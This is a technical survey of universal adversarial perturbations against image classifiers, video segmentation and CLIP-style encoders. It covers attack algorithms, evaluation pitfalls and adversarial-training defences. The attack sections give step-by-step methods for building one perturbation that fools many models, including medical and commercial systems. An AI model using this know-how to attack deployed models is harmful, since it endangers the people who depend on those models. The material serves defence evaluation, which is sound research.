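# Defences against universal adversarial perturbations, and what high-dimensional concentration implies for them

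## What a universal perturbation is and how a defence is scored

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed pattern of small changes to pixel values that makes an image classifier err on most of the images it is added to. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too faint to notice can alter a neural network's answer for a photograph if someone computes the change for that photograph. An attacker can compute a UAP once and then add it to pictures that nobody has taken yet, which makes it a practical concern for anyone who runs a vision model that someone might want to attack. It is also, in a precise sense, easier to defend against than perturbations computed for each image.

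### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A classifier is a function k that takes an input x and returns a label k(x), such as "tabby cat". When x is an image, it is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in total, so it is a point in 150,528-dimensional space. A perturbation v is a list of the same length, and the attacker submits x + v in place of x.

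The attacker has to keep v small, since anyone can fool a classifier by painting over the picture. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (ordinary Euclidean length). The budget, written ε, is the largest size allowed in whichever norm the tester has chosen. A popular choice in work on UAPs is an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255 on images whose values run from 0 to 1 (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*). Each value may then move by up to ten of the 255 brightness steps that an ordinary image file can store.

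Some results use the ℓ2 norm and others the ℓ∞ norm, so it helps to convert between them. A pattern that changes all 150,528 values by the full 10/255 has an ℓ2 length of √150,528 × 10/255, which is about 388 × 0.0392, or 15.2. This is the longest a pattern can be within the ℓ∞ budget. A pattern with the same ℓ2 length can still break that budget, however. It could change about 231 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, which would be far over the ℓ∞ limit and visible as a speck.

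### The original discovery

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) were the first to show that such patterns exist for deep image classifiers. They searched for a vector v within the budget such that k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a chosen share of natural images.

Their algorithm starts from v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images one at a time. If v doesn't already change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest addition to v that would move the perturbed image across the decision boundary, the surface that separates regions with different labels. It adds this to v and, if v then exceeds the budget, replaces v with the nearest vector within the budget. It repeats the pass until v changes the labels of the target share of the sample images.

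The experiments used ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The team computed each pattern from 10,000 training images and tested it on the 50,000 separate validation images. With the ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, one pattern changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the validation images, depending on the network. With an ℓ2 budget of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale (about 7.8 on the 0–1 scale, and about 4% of the length of an average image), the range was 82.0% to 90.3%. The patterns worked almost as well on the validation images as on the images used to compute them. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled the network GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

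A UAP changes a network's labels far more often than random noise of the same size. On the network CaffeNet, the UAP of ℓ2 length 2,000 changed the label for 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length changed it for 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that, for most images, random noise would have to be about ten times as long to change the label. They attributed the difference to correlations between the orientations of the decision boundary near different images.

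The patterns also transfer between networks. The one built for VGG-19 fooled the five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images, and the worst pairing of any two networks still had a fooling rate of 39.2%. An attacker without access to the target model can therefore build the pattern on a substitute and expect a fair amount of success. A single network can also have several different patterns. Shuffling the sample images produced five UAPs for GoogLeNet that were nearly perpendicular, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. A filter that recognises one known pattern may therefore not help against another.

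The networks date from 2012 to 2015, and attacks on them have since become stronger. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attacked largely the same networks with the same 10/255 budget, and the early figures now seem to underestimate the harm possible.

| Network | Fooling rate, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Fooling rate, Zhang and colleagues (2025) |
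|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (CaffeNet in the earlier work, a close variant) | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 92.9% |

Newer models are vulnerable too. *SAM3*, a recent model, outlines an object and tracks it through a video after the user marks it with a click, a box or a mask. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) reports that a single pattern, computed using only masks, lowered SAM3's score on a standard benchmark to 7.1 out of 100 when users clicked on the object instead.

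### Three attackers that are easy to confuse

The word "universal" turns up for two different things in this literature, and most work on adversarial robustness concerns neither of them.

| Attacker's product | What stays the same | What varies | Must the attacker have the image first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-specific perturbation | The classifier | The input, with a new perturbation for each | Yes |
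| Universal adversarial perturbation | The classifier and the perturbation | The input | No |
| Universal adversarial example | One altered input | The classifier | Yes |

A universal adversarial example is a single image altered so that it fools several classifiers. The same alteration may or may not work on other images. Universality across classifiers and universality across images can occur together, as the transfer results above show. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), for example, describes patterns that work across images and across many versions of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. But the two properties are separate, so a proof about one does not automatically apply to the other.

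For defence, the most important distinction is between an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each input and one who must use the same perturbation for all inputs. The input-specific attacker succeeds if, *for* most inputs, *there exists* a perturbation that causes an error. The universal attacker succeeds only if *there exists* a single perturbation that causes an error *for* most inputs. The input-specific attacker can copy any universal attack by choosing the same v every time, but the universal attacker can't always copy an input-specific attack, because the best perturbations for different inputs may point in different directions.

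Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, write this as a chain of inequalities between expected losses. Let L be the classifier's loss on an input (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) and let E denote the average over inputs. Then, for any one budget that allows v = 0,

E[L(x)] ≤ max over v of E[L(x + v)] ≤ E[max over v of L(x + v)].

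The left-hand term is the loss on clean inputs, the middle term is the loss under the worst UAP, and the right-hand term is the loss when each input gets its own worst perturbation. The left inequality holds because the attacker can choose v = 0. The right inequality holds because an attacker who perturbs each input separately can copy the worst UAP onto every input. The same ordering holds for error counts.

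A toy example shows how much weaker a universal attack can be than an input-specific one. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, half of them +1 and half −1, and the classifier correctly labels each as positive or negative by its sign. The attacker has a budget of 1.5, the most any input can be shifted. An input-specific attacker can move each +1 to −0.5 and each −1 to +0.5, so the classifier gets every input wrong. A universal attacker must add the same number to every input, which moves half of them further from the boundary at zero, so the error rate cannot exceed 50%.

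Real classifiers can show an even wider gap. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to resist UAPs with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly labelled 93.5% of clean test images and 91.8% of images carrying the strongest UAP the team could find, but only 17.2% under a standard attack that computed a perturbation for each image. The defence would count as a failure if judged on per-image attacks, even though the shared perturbation reduced its accuracy by less than two points. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of robustness differ because an attacker who has the image can weaken features already in it, such as the edges of a window, while a shared pattern can only add structure, since its maker does not know where the edges will be.

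The ordering holds only at equal budgets, and published tests often use unequal ones. Shafahi and colleagues observe that on ImageNet, input-specific changes of 2/255 are often enough to seriously degrade an undefended classifier, while work on UAPs generally allows 10/255. A model that withstands input-specific attacks at the smaller budget is therefore not guaranteed to withstand a UAP at the larger one.

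### The scores

Three numbers describe how well a defended classifier performs. In their definitions, y is the correct label of the input x, and P is the share of inputs for which a statement holds.

- Clean accuracy is P[k(x) = y], the share of untouched images that the classifier gets right.
- Accuracy under the worst UAP is the minimum, over all v within the budget, of P[k(x + v) = y].
- The fooling rate of a pattern v is P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)], the share of images whose predicted label changes.

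Papers on attacks usually report the fooling rate, partly because computing it does not require the correct labels. But it can be a misleading measure of a defence. Suppose a classifier gets 70 images out of 100 right, and a UAP changes 40 predictions: 25 from right to wrong, 5 from wrong to right and 10 from one wrong label to another. The fooling rate is 40%, but accuracy has fallen by only 20 points, to 50%. Shafahi and colleagues preferred to report accuracy for this sort of reason. A low fooling rate can also mislead, since a classifier that gives every image the same label has a fooling rate of zero but is useless. Any claim of robustness should therefore be accompanied by clean accuracy.

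Some attackers want the model to give images a particular wrong label. The targeted fooling rate is the share of images that get that label.

The second score, accuracy under the worst pattern within the budget, can't be measured exactly because nobody can try every pattern. A tester instead reports accuracy under the most harmful pattern found. A better search may find a more harmful one, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. A certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no pattern within the budget can push the error rate above some level, gives a lower limit. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) defines the true worst case for fooling rates as the smallest number γ such that no pattern within the budget has a fooling rate above γ.

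Another way to score a defence is to fix the error rate and find the smallest budget that reaches it, which avoids relying on a single, somewhat arbitrary ε. Mummadi and colleagues searched for the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which one pattern causes 75% errors. It was at most 14.9 brightness steps for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and at most 8.4 for one trained on 200 ImageNet classes.

### Why a pattern computed in advance matters

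Universal perturbations merit their own defences even though an input-specific attacker is always at least as dangerous. This is partly because robustness to input-specific attacks reduces clean accuracy, and partly because such attacks are often infeasible. Tailoring a perturbation requires the exact input, as *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) points out, and Xu and Singh argue that in many real settings an attacker cannot compute and apply a new one in time. A UAP is computed beforehand, so the attacker only has to add it to the input during the attack.

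The addition need not even happen inside a computer. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed a few translucent dots on a sticker and placed it over a camera lens, where it altered every frame in the same way. In tests on real video the classifier's accuracy on the chosen objects fell to 27%, and about half the time it gave the very label the team had picked. (The dots blend with the image and are not a simple sum with a fixed budget, and each sticker aimed at one class of object, so this is a cousin of the UAP as defined above.)

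Digital versions take little data or computation to make. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 900 images and about 13 minutes on one desktop graphics card to compute a pattern against UNI2-h, a model for microscope images of tissue. The pattern changed brightness by at most 20 steps, and it lowered the model's accuracy at sorting tissue into nine types from 97.37% to 12.27% on images not used to compute it. The same pattern lowered the accuracy of Virchow2, another laboratory's model, from 97.23% to 25.52%. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect.

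Wang and colleagues also tried the tailored attack, which uses a separate pattern for each image. It brought accuracy on those images to zero, so an attacker who has the patient's slide in advance does better with this attack. The same patterns left accuracy at 95.00% when added to other images. Which attacker to plan for therefore depends on who can access the input, and when. Xu and Singh warn that a defence built for UAPs may give a false sense of security where tailored attacks are feasible.

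So a defender who faces only shared perturbations has a weaker opponent, in theory. But some theorems about high-dimensional spaces show that, for certain distributions of inputs, almost every input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong, which seems to make any defence futile. Whether this applies to UAPs depends on whether the same geometry yields one shared perturbation as well as a separate one for each input, and on whether real images are distributed as the theorems assume.

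## Building the attacks a defence must be tested against

The accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper limit on a defence's worst-case accuracy, so a useless defence can score well if the search for perturbations is weak. Most of the work in testing a defence therefore goes into building the attack.

### The test procedure

1. Fix the norm and the budget, and write down what the attacker knows. The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights and a full description of the defence.
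2. Compute a UAP on one set of images. For ImageNet the custom is to use ten training images from each of the 1,000 classes.
3. Score it on images that played no part in step 2, usually the 50,000 validation images. Record the accuracy on clean images, on images carrying the UAP, and on images carrying random noise of the same size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other methods, random starting points and samples of images, and keep the lowest accuracy.
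5. Attack the complete defended system in the same way, with every filter, detector and source of randomness switched on.

It pays to run steps 2 to 4 on the undefended network first. With a budget of 10/255, good attacks change the labels of more than 90% of ImageNet images on the older networks. A tester whose attack manages 60% probably has a bug or too few images, and should find out before the defence gets the credit. (Keeping the lowest of several scores is slightly unfair to the defence, because some of the variation is chance. With 50,000 images the standard error is only about 0.2 percentage points, so this hardly matters.)

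### Gradient ascent on one shared vector

The original algorithm worked out a separate boundary crossing for each image and added up the results. The method that has since become standard, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced along with their defence, treats the search as an ordinary optimisation problem:

maximise over v: (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x₁ to x_N are the fitting images, yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ, and L is the loss the network was trained to reduce. The search runs as follows.

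1. Set v to zero or to random noise within the budget.
2. Draw a mini-batch B, a random handful of the fitting images, and add the current v to each.
3. Compute g = (1/|B|) Σ ∇ᵥL(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), the average over the batch of the gradient, which is the direction of change in v that raises the loss fastest.
4. Move every value in v by a small step α, up where g is positive and down where it is negative.
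5. Cut back any value that has left the range from −ε to ε. (With an ℓ2 budget, shrink the whole vector to length ε if it has grown longer.)
6. Return to step 2 with a new batch.

Steps 4 and 5 together give the update formula

v ← clip_ε(v + α · sign(g)).

The averaging in step 3 makes the pattern universal. Where the gradients from different images in a batch would push a pixel in opposite directions, they largely cancel, leaving a direction that works against many of the images at once. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, ran this baseline with α = 1/255, batches of 250 and 20 passes over 10,000 images, for a total of 800 steps. At a budget of 10/255, a perturbation value that starts at zero needs ten steps in the same direction to reach its limit.

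The loss on each image needs a cap. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss has no upper limit, so one image can dominate the average. Suppose one pattern raises the loss to 500 on one image out of 100 and leaves it at 0.1 on the others, while another pattern raises it to 3 on all 100, which means the network gives the correct label a probability of only 5%. The average loss is 5.1 for the first pattern and 3 for the second, so the search selects the first, which fools only one image. Shafahi and colleagues cap each image's loss at a value β. With β = 9, the averages become 0.19 and 3, and the search selects the second pattern. An image whose loss has passed the cap also contributes no gradient, so later steps raise the loss on images still below the cap. In their tests on the Inception-V3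 network, the attack with β = 9 did more damage than the attack with no cap.

This method is stronger and faster than the original. Given the same 5,000 ImageNet images and ten passes over them, it cut VGG-16's validation accuracy from 70.9% to 22.5% in 953 seconds, while the original algorithm cut it to 36.0% in 6,076 seconds.

The choice of update rule can greatly affect an attack's strength. Shafahi and colleagues tried four rules at a budget of 8/255 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy. Plain gradient steps, which follow g rather than its sign, left accuracy at 42.6%. The sign rule, a version with momentum and the Adam optimiser all left it between 13% and 14%. A tester who tried only plain steps would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by a factor of about three.

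### Stronger searches

Sign steps ignore the size of the gradient, which is a weakness when batches are small. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 1.00 on one batch and −0.01 on the next. The sign rule moves the pixel up by α and then down by α, so the two steps cancel even though the first gradient is 100 times larger. Larger batches give steadier gradients, but Liu and colleagues argue that they also tend to produce perturbations that work on the fitting images but transfer poorly to new ones. Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), makes a trial run of small-batch steps on a temporary copy of v, adds up the raw gradients from the run, and then takes a single step on the real v using the sign of the sum. In the example above the sum is 0.99, so the pixel moves up. With only 500 fitting images, SGA raised the average fooling rate over five ImageNet networks from 63.0% to 78.6%.

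DM-UAP, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, deliberately makes the search for v harder. Before each update of v, it slightly adjusts the weights of a temporary copy of the network to lower the loss on the clean batch, then slightly adjusts the images to lower it further. It then updates v to raise the loss on this more confident network and these easier images. Formally, it maximises, over v, the average of L(θᵢ*, xᵢ* + v, yᵢ), where θᵢ* and xᵢ* are the weights and the image that minimise the loss within distance ρ of the real weights and distance r of the real image. In practice, each batch shares one set of adjusted weights. The adjustments start tiny and grow with each pass, because the search makes poor progress if they are at full size from the start. The idea is that a pattern that works on many nearby networks and images relies less on the quirks of the ones it was fitted to.

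Zhang and colleagues compared the main methods on five networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) at a budget of 10/255, and measured these fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set. GAP is a generator method, described below, and AT-UAP is an earlier method that adjusts the images but not the weights.

| Method | ResNet-152, 500 fitting images | ResNet-152, 10,000 | Mean of five networks, 500 | Mean of five networks, 10,000 |
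|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 18.0% | 57.4% | 27.1% | 69.4% |
| GAP | 46.7% | 73.8% | 56.5% | 81.9% |
| Standard gradient ascent | 18.9% | 90.3% | 60.4% | 91.7% |
| SGA | 43.0% | 92.9% | 77.9% | 94.5% |
| AT-UAP | 80.5% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 94.7% |
| DM-UAP | 83.9% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 95.9% |

With 10,000 images, the average fooling rates of the four gradient methods are within about four points of each other, and Liu and colleagues report 95.9% for SGA with momentum, level with DM-UAP. With 500 images, the choice of method matters much more. The pattern from standard gradient ascent changes ResNet-152's label on about one image in five, while the one from DM-UAP changes it on 84% of images. A tester with few images, as is common in medicine, should therefore not rely on the standard method alone. DM-UAP takes longer, at about 2 hours 21 minutes for VGG-16 against 28 minutes for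 standard gradient ascent, but each pattern only has to be computed once.

### Generators, and attacks without the training data

Some methods train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce the pattern. The generator turns random noise into a pattern, which the method scales to the budget and adds to a batch of images. The method then uses the target classifier's loss on those images to update the generator's weights, while the classifier stays fixed. One such method, NAG, also rewards the generator when different noise inputs lead to patterns with different effects inside the classifier, so a single training run can supply many different UAPs. This makes generators useful against a defence that may have learnt to recognise a few patterns, but they aren't otherwise stronger. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng,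 Luo and colleagues, 2023) found no significant difference in fooling rate between generators and attacks that optimise the pattern directly when both used the same loss functions. The choice of loss function mattered more. For untargeted attacks, the simplest loss was also the best overall. It minimises the cosine similarity between the classifier's outputs before and after the pattern is added.

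An attacker doesn't need the classifier's training images either, so keeping them secret is not much of a defence. The earliest method to do without them, Fast Feature Fool, feeds the pattern to the network by itself and maximises the average activation in every layer, on the theory that high activations will drown out whatever a real image contributes. It fooled VGG-16 on only 47.1% of images, according to the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues. Later methods fit the pattern to other images instead. Fitting to COCO, a different collection of photographs, fooled VGG-16 on 92.2% of images, compared with 94.3% when the same method used ImageNet images. Fitting to artificial jigsaw patterns gave 89.5%, compared with 97.4% with ImageNet images. The loss was larger on ResNet-152, where the jigsaw version dropped from 90.2% to 65.4%.

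### Attacking the complete system

Every gradient method fails if the gradient is missing or misleading, and many defences make it so, sometimes by accident. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the best-known demonstration, though it concerns input-specific attacks. It examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Attacks designed to get around this, within each defence's stated threat model, broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. On their own, the six kept accuracies between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55%, on the easy task of recognising handwritten digits. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the better of them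 kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of blockage and a remedy for each.

- The defence may contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. If a cleaning step c returns roughly the image it received, the attacker can run the image through c and the network as usual, and then compute the gradient as though c had done nothing. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many. The attacker has to keep the real c when computing the loss, because replacing it there as well made the attack far weaker or useless.
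- The defence may be random, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient from one random draw is then a poor guide to the next. The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws at every step.
- The defence may run a long loop of computation, through which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker can rewrite the problem in different variables so that the search avoids the loop.

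The first two remedies apply directly to UAPs, since the standard method already averages gradients over images. Against a random cleaning step, the tester replaces g with an average over the images in the batch and several draws of the randomness, and treats the cleaning step as the identity when computing each gradient. The 2018 results show that a standard attack's failure is weak evidence of robustness. They do not show that defences against UAPs fail, because a defence can fail against input-specific perturbations and still resist one shared across images.

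Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of a blocked gradient:

- a single large step does more damage than many small ones;
- an attack without access to the network does more damage than one with full access;
- random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses;
- a much larger budget does not help the attacker;
- an unlimited budget does not bring the classifier to complete failure.

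The last of these needs adjusting for a UAP, because accuracy need not fall to zero. If the budget covers the full range of pixel values and the system cuts values back to that range, a pattern of +1 everywhere turns every image white. The classifier can't tell the images apart, so its accuracy on a test set with equal classes is 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with 1,000. If a defended system scores noticeably above these figures at the full budget, the search has failed to find a more effective perturbation that exists.

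These checks can expose a bad test, but passing them doesn't prove that a test is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observe in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat passing all five as proof that their defence did not block gradients, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. The five symptoms don't cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned.

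A tester who suspects that a defence is blocking the gradient can use attacks that don't need it. One option is to compute the pattern on a different network. Patterns that DM-UAP computed on ViT-B, a transformer, fooled the five older networks on 54.6% of images on average, even though their architectures are very different from ViT-B's. If a borrowed pattern does more damage than one computed on the defended system, the search on the defended system has failed. Another option is evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate patterns, combines and mutates the most harmful ones, and needs only the classifier's outputs. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* to lower accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on the transformer ViT-B/16 after 64 rounds. They limit the size of the pattern differently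 from the 10/255 rule, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

An attack can also miss part of the system even when nothing blocks its gradients. The video model SAM3 stores a memory of the object the user marked and uses it to find that object in later frames. Earlier attacks mainly tried to erase the visible outline. According to *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, traces of the object survived in the stored memory even when the outline had vanished, so the model could recover the object later. When users supplied a mask, the best earlier attack lowered SAM3's score from 92.2 to 55.4 out of 100. A pattern with the same 10/255 budget and training set-up, but aimed at the memory and at how later frames use it, lowered the score to 8.4. SAM3 had no defence in this experiment, so anyone who ran only the older attack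 would have mistaken the 47-point gap between the two for robustness.

### Other ways a test goes wrong

Testing a defended network only on stored UAPs made for the undefended one is inadequate, because a defence can pass by learning those particular patterns. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that an early attempt to retrain networks on precomputed UAPs brought only marginal gains against new ones, and they suggest that such networks become robust only to the fixed patterns they have seen. Computing a new UAP against the finished defence can expose this problem. If accuracy is much lower on the new UAP than on the stored ones, the stored-pattern score is little evidence of robustness.

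Too few search steps have a similar effect. The search was too short if the loss is still rising when the search ends, or if doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy further. Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000 steps, depending on the defence, and found that approximate gradients for cleaning steps often required more search steps than exact gradients did. The same check applies to the number of fitting images. Shafahi and colleagues found that attacks on ImageNet improved markedly once there were more fitting images than classes.

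Testing the pattern on the images it was fitted to introduces two opposing errors. The pattern works unusually well on those images, which makes the attack look stronger. But if they come from the classifier's training set, the classifier is also unusually accurate on them, which makes the defence look stronger. In Shafahi and colleagues' results, Inception-V1's accuracy under attack was 17.2% on training images and 19.8% on validation images, so the first error was larger. VGG-16 scored 23.1% and 22.5%, so the second was larger, partly because its clean accuracy was more than ten points higher on training images. The gaps are small here because the team fitted the pattern to 5,000 images. They could be much larger with a few hundred, and reporting both scores reveals the problem.

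Finally, without testing random noise, a defender can't distinguish an effective attack from general fragility in the classifier. If noise of the same size does about as much harm as the UAP, either the search has failed or the classifier breaks under any disturbance, and the defender needs to know which. The noise has to match the UAP in ℓ2 length as well as ℓ∞ budget. Noise drawn uniformly between −10/255 and 10/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but on a 224 by 224 colour image its ℓ2 length is only about 8.8, compared with 15.2 for a pattern that uses the full budget at every value. Setting each value to +10/255 or −10/255 by a coin toss gives noise of the full length.

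### Vision-language encoders

Defences for CLIP and similar models need broader tests, because one image encoder often serves many products and has no fixed list of classes. Recent attacks push the encoder's numerical summary of each image away from its clean value, or towards the summary of a chosen phrase. *X-Transfer Attacks* describes a search over 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP encoders at a budget of 12/255. The search more often uses the encoders that the current pattern fools least, but still revisits the others. The resulting pattern transfers better as the pool grows, and a single pattern disrupts classification, image retrieval, captioning and question answering, including in larger models built on CLIP. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports targeted patterns built from one public CLIP model, with no access to the target models or their data. Across 85 models, the best success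 rates on four standard datasets ranged from 85.1% to 99.4%, and success rates reached 84% on commercial services, including image search and the chatbots of the time. The attacker may not even need to alter every image. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) trained patterns for chatbots that read several images at once, so that a few altered images draw the model's attention and corrupt its handling of the clean ones. A defender whose product relies on a public encoder should test patterns built on other public encoders as well as on their own, and score every task the encoder supports, since a defence that preserves classification may still leave captions or search results wrong.

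## Training the classifier against a shared perturbation

Retraining is the most direct defence against a UAP. The defender adds harmful patterns to the training images, keeps the correct labels, and trains until the patterns stop causing errors. But an attacker can then compute a new pattern against the retrained network, so the training patterns have to change as the network does.

### The training problem

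Write θ for the network's weights. A defender who expects one shared perturbation wants to solve

minimise over θ: max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of (1/N) Σ L(θ, xᵢ + v, yᵢ).

Ordinary adversarial training, which researchers developed against input-specific attacks, solves

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ max over ‖vᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + vᵢ, yᵢ).

The only difference between the two problems is that the first takes the maximum outside the average and the second takes it inside. By the ordering of losses given earlier, ordinary adversarial training reduces an upper bound on the loss under the worst UAP, so it also defends against UAPs. But the bound can be loose, and training may then lower clean accuracy to reduce a loss that no shared perturbation could cause.

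In ordinary adversarial training, the inner maximum usually comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a few sign steps on each image and clips the result to the budget after each step. The shared maximum is harder to compute because a good UAP takes hundreds of steps over thousands of images, and the weights change after every batch. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that N attack steps per weight update can make training take N + 1 times as long, which would be 801 times for the standard 800-step attack.

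The earliest shortcut was to compute a few UAPs once and fine-tune the network on them. Mummadi and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 in five rounds, each with ten new patterns and five epochs (passes over the training images) of fine-tuning. Every form of adversarial training they tried gave a better combination of clean accuracy and robustness. They attribute the shortcut's weaker results to overfitting to the fixed patterns, which is also the survey's explanation. The shortcut was also slower, averaging 3,118 seconds per epoch against 189 for adversarial training, because the original UAP algorithm is so slow.

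### Updating one pattern throughout training

Universal adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, never computes a UAP from scratch. It keeps one v for the whole of training and improves it a little with each batch:

1. Add the current v to every image in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower the loss.
3. Compute g, the batch average of the gradient with respect to v, and set v ← clip_ε(v + ε · sign(g)).
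4. Keep v and move on to the next batch.

Each step in v is as large as the whole budget, so if v starts at zero, its values are always −ε, 0 or +ε. Two batches in a row that push a value in the same direction can take it from one extreme to the other. This lets the pattern change quickly as the weights change, but Mummadi and colleagues still doubt that a pattern updated this way can keep up with the network.

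Steps 2 and 3 each need a gradient computation, so training takes about twice as long as normal. A faster version computes both gradients at once and updates θ and v together, which adds almost no computation to normal training.

The full version produced the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, which kept 91.8% accuracy under a UAP with a budget of 8/255, compared with 9.2% for an undefended network. The faster version, which halves the training time, had the same clean accuracy of 93.5% but kept only 86.1% under attack. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where the budget was 10/255. AlexNet, a small network, had 56.4% clean accuracy and 3.9% under attack without a defence. These became 49.5% and 42.0% with the full version, and 48.4% and 28.3% with the faster one. That is about 14 points less accuracy under attack, a large loss for the time saved. The accuracy of ResNet-101, a larger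 network, rose from 7.2% to 74.4% under attack.

The rule for updating v matters as much in training as in testing. Shafahi and colleagues found that plain gradient steps left the network relatively vulnerable, whereas sign steps and the Adam optimiser both worked. They also describe a useful check: record accuracy on each batch just before and just after the update to v. The two accuracy curves show a clear gap with sign steps but coincide with plain gradient steps, so in the latter case the network is in effect training against no adversary.

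### Sharing a perturbation across part of a batch

Mummadi and colleagues start from ordinary adversarial training and make its attacker share. Their method, shared adversarial training, splits a batch of d images into d/s groups of s images each. It runs PGD on each group to find one perturbation that raises the group's average loss, adds this perturbation to all s images, and updates the weights. With s = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training. As s grows, the attacker becomes more like a universal one. If each larger group is the union of two smaller ones, and the attacker always finds the best perturbation, the expected losses obey

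ρ(1) ≥ ρ(2) ≥ ρ(4) ≥ … ≥ ρ(d) ≥ ρ_universal,

where ρ(s) is the loss with groups of s. Each step holds because the two smaller groups could always use the larger group's perturbation. Training with a large s thus pushes down a tighter bound on the loss that matters. The group's perturbation need not work on new images, so s can be far smaller than the thousands of images that go into a real UAP. (Xu and Singh apply a related idea, perturbations that several inputs have in common, in training designed to yield proofs.)

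The network minimises σ times the loss on perturbed images plus 1 − σ times the loss on clean ones, where σ is a weight between 0 and 1. As in the standard attack, the attacker's loss on each image is capped. The cap here is −log 0.2, about 1.61, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct label below 20%.

The CIFAR-10 tests used a ResNet-20 with 93.25% clean accuracy. Before the defence, its score, again the smallest budget found to cause a 75% error rate, was 14.9 brightness steps. The table shows the effect of sharing perturbations.

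| Images sharing a perturbation (s) | Trained at 8/255 with σ = 0.7: clean accuracy, budget for 75% errors | Most robust model with 89.5–90.5% clean accuracy: budget for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5%, 45.8 steps | 38.1 steps (trained at 4/255) |
| 8 | 89.1%, 39.8 steps | 37.1 steps (trained at 6/255) |
| 64 | 91.7%, 30.9 steps | 44.1 steps (trained at 14/255) |

At a fixed training budget ε, increasing the group size s makes the network more accurate on clean images but less robust, because a shared perturbation is a weaker attack. The benefit comes from also raising ε, which trades the recovered accuracy for robustness. Groups of 8 brought no benefit in this comparison, and preliminary tests suggested little further gain beyond 64.

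The scores are noisy, because each is an upper limit from a search, tested on 512 images, so differences of one or two steps mean little. With s = 64 and σ = 0.5, for example, raising the training budget from 10 to 14 steps lowered the score from 38.1 to 37.6. The advantage of sharing was smaller on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where the network was a wide ResNet-50 with 77.6% clean accuracy. Groups of 32 reached 25.6 steps at 72.7% clean accuracy, against 23.9 steps at 71.8% for ordinary adversarial training and 8.4 steps for the undefended network. At around 75% clean accuracy, the two methods scored about the same.

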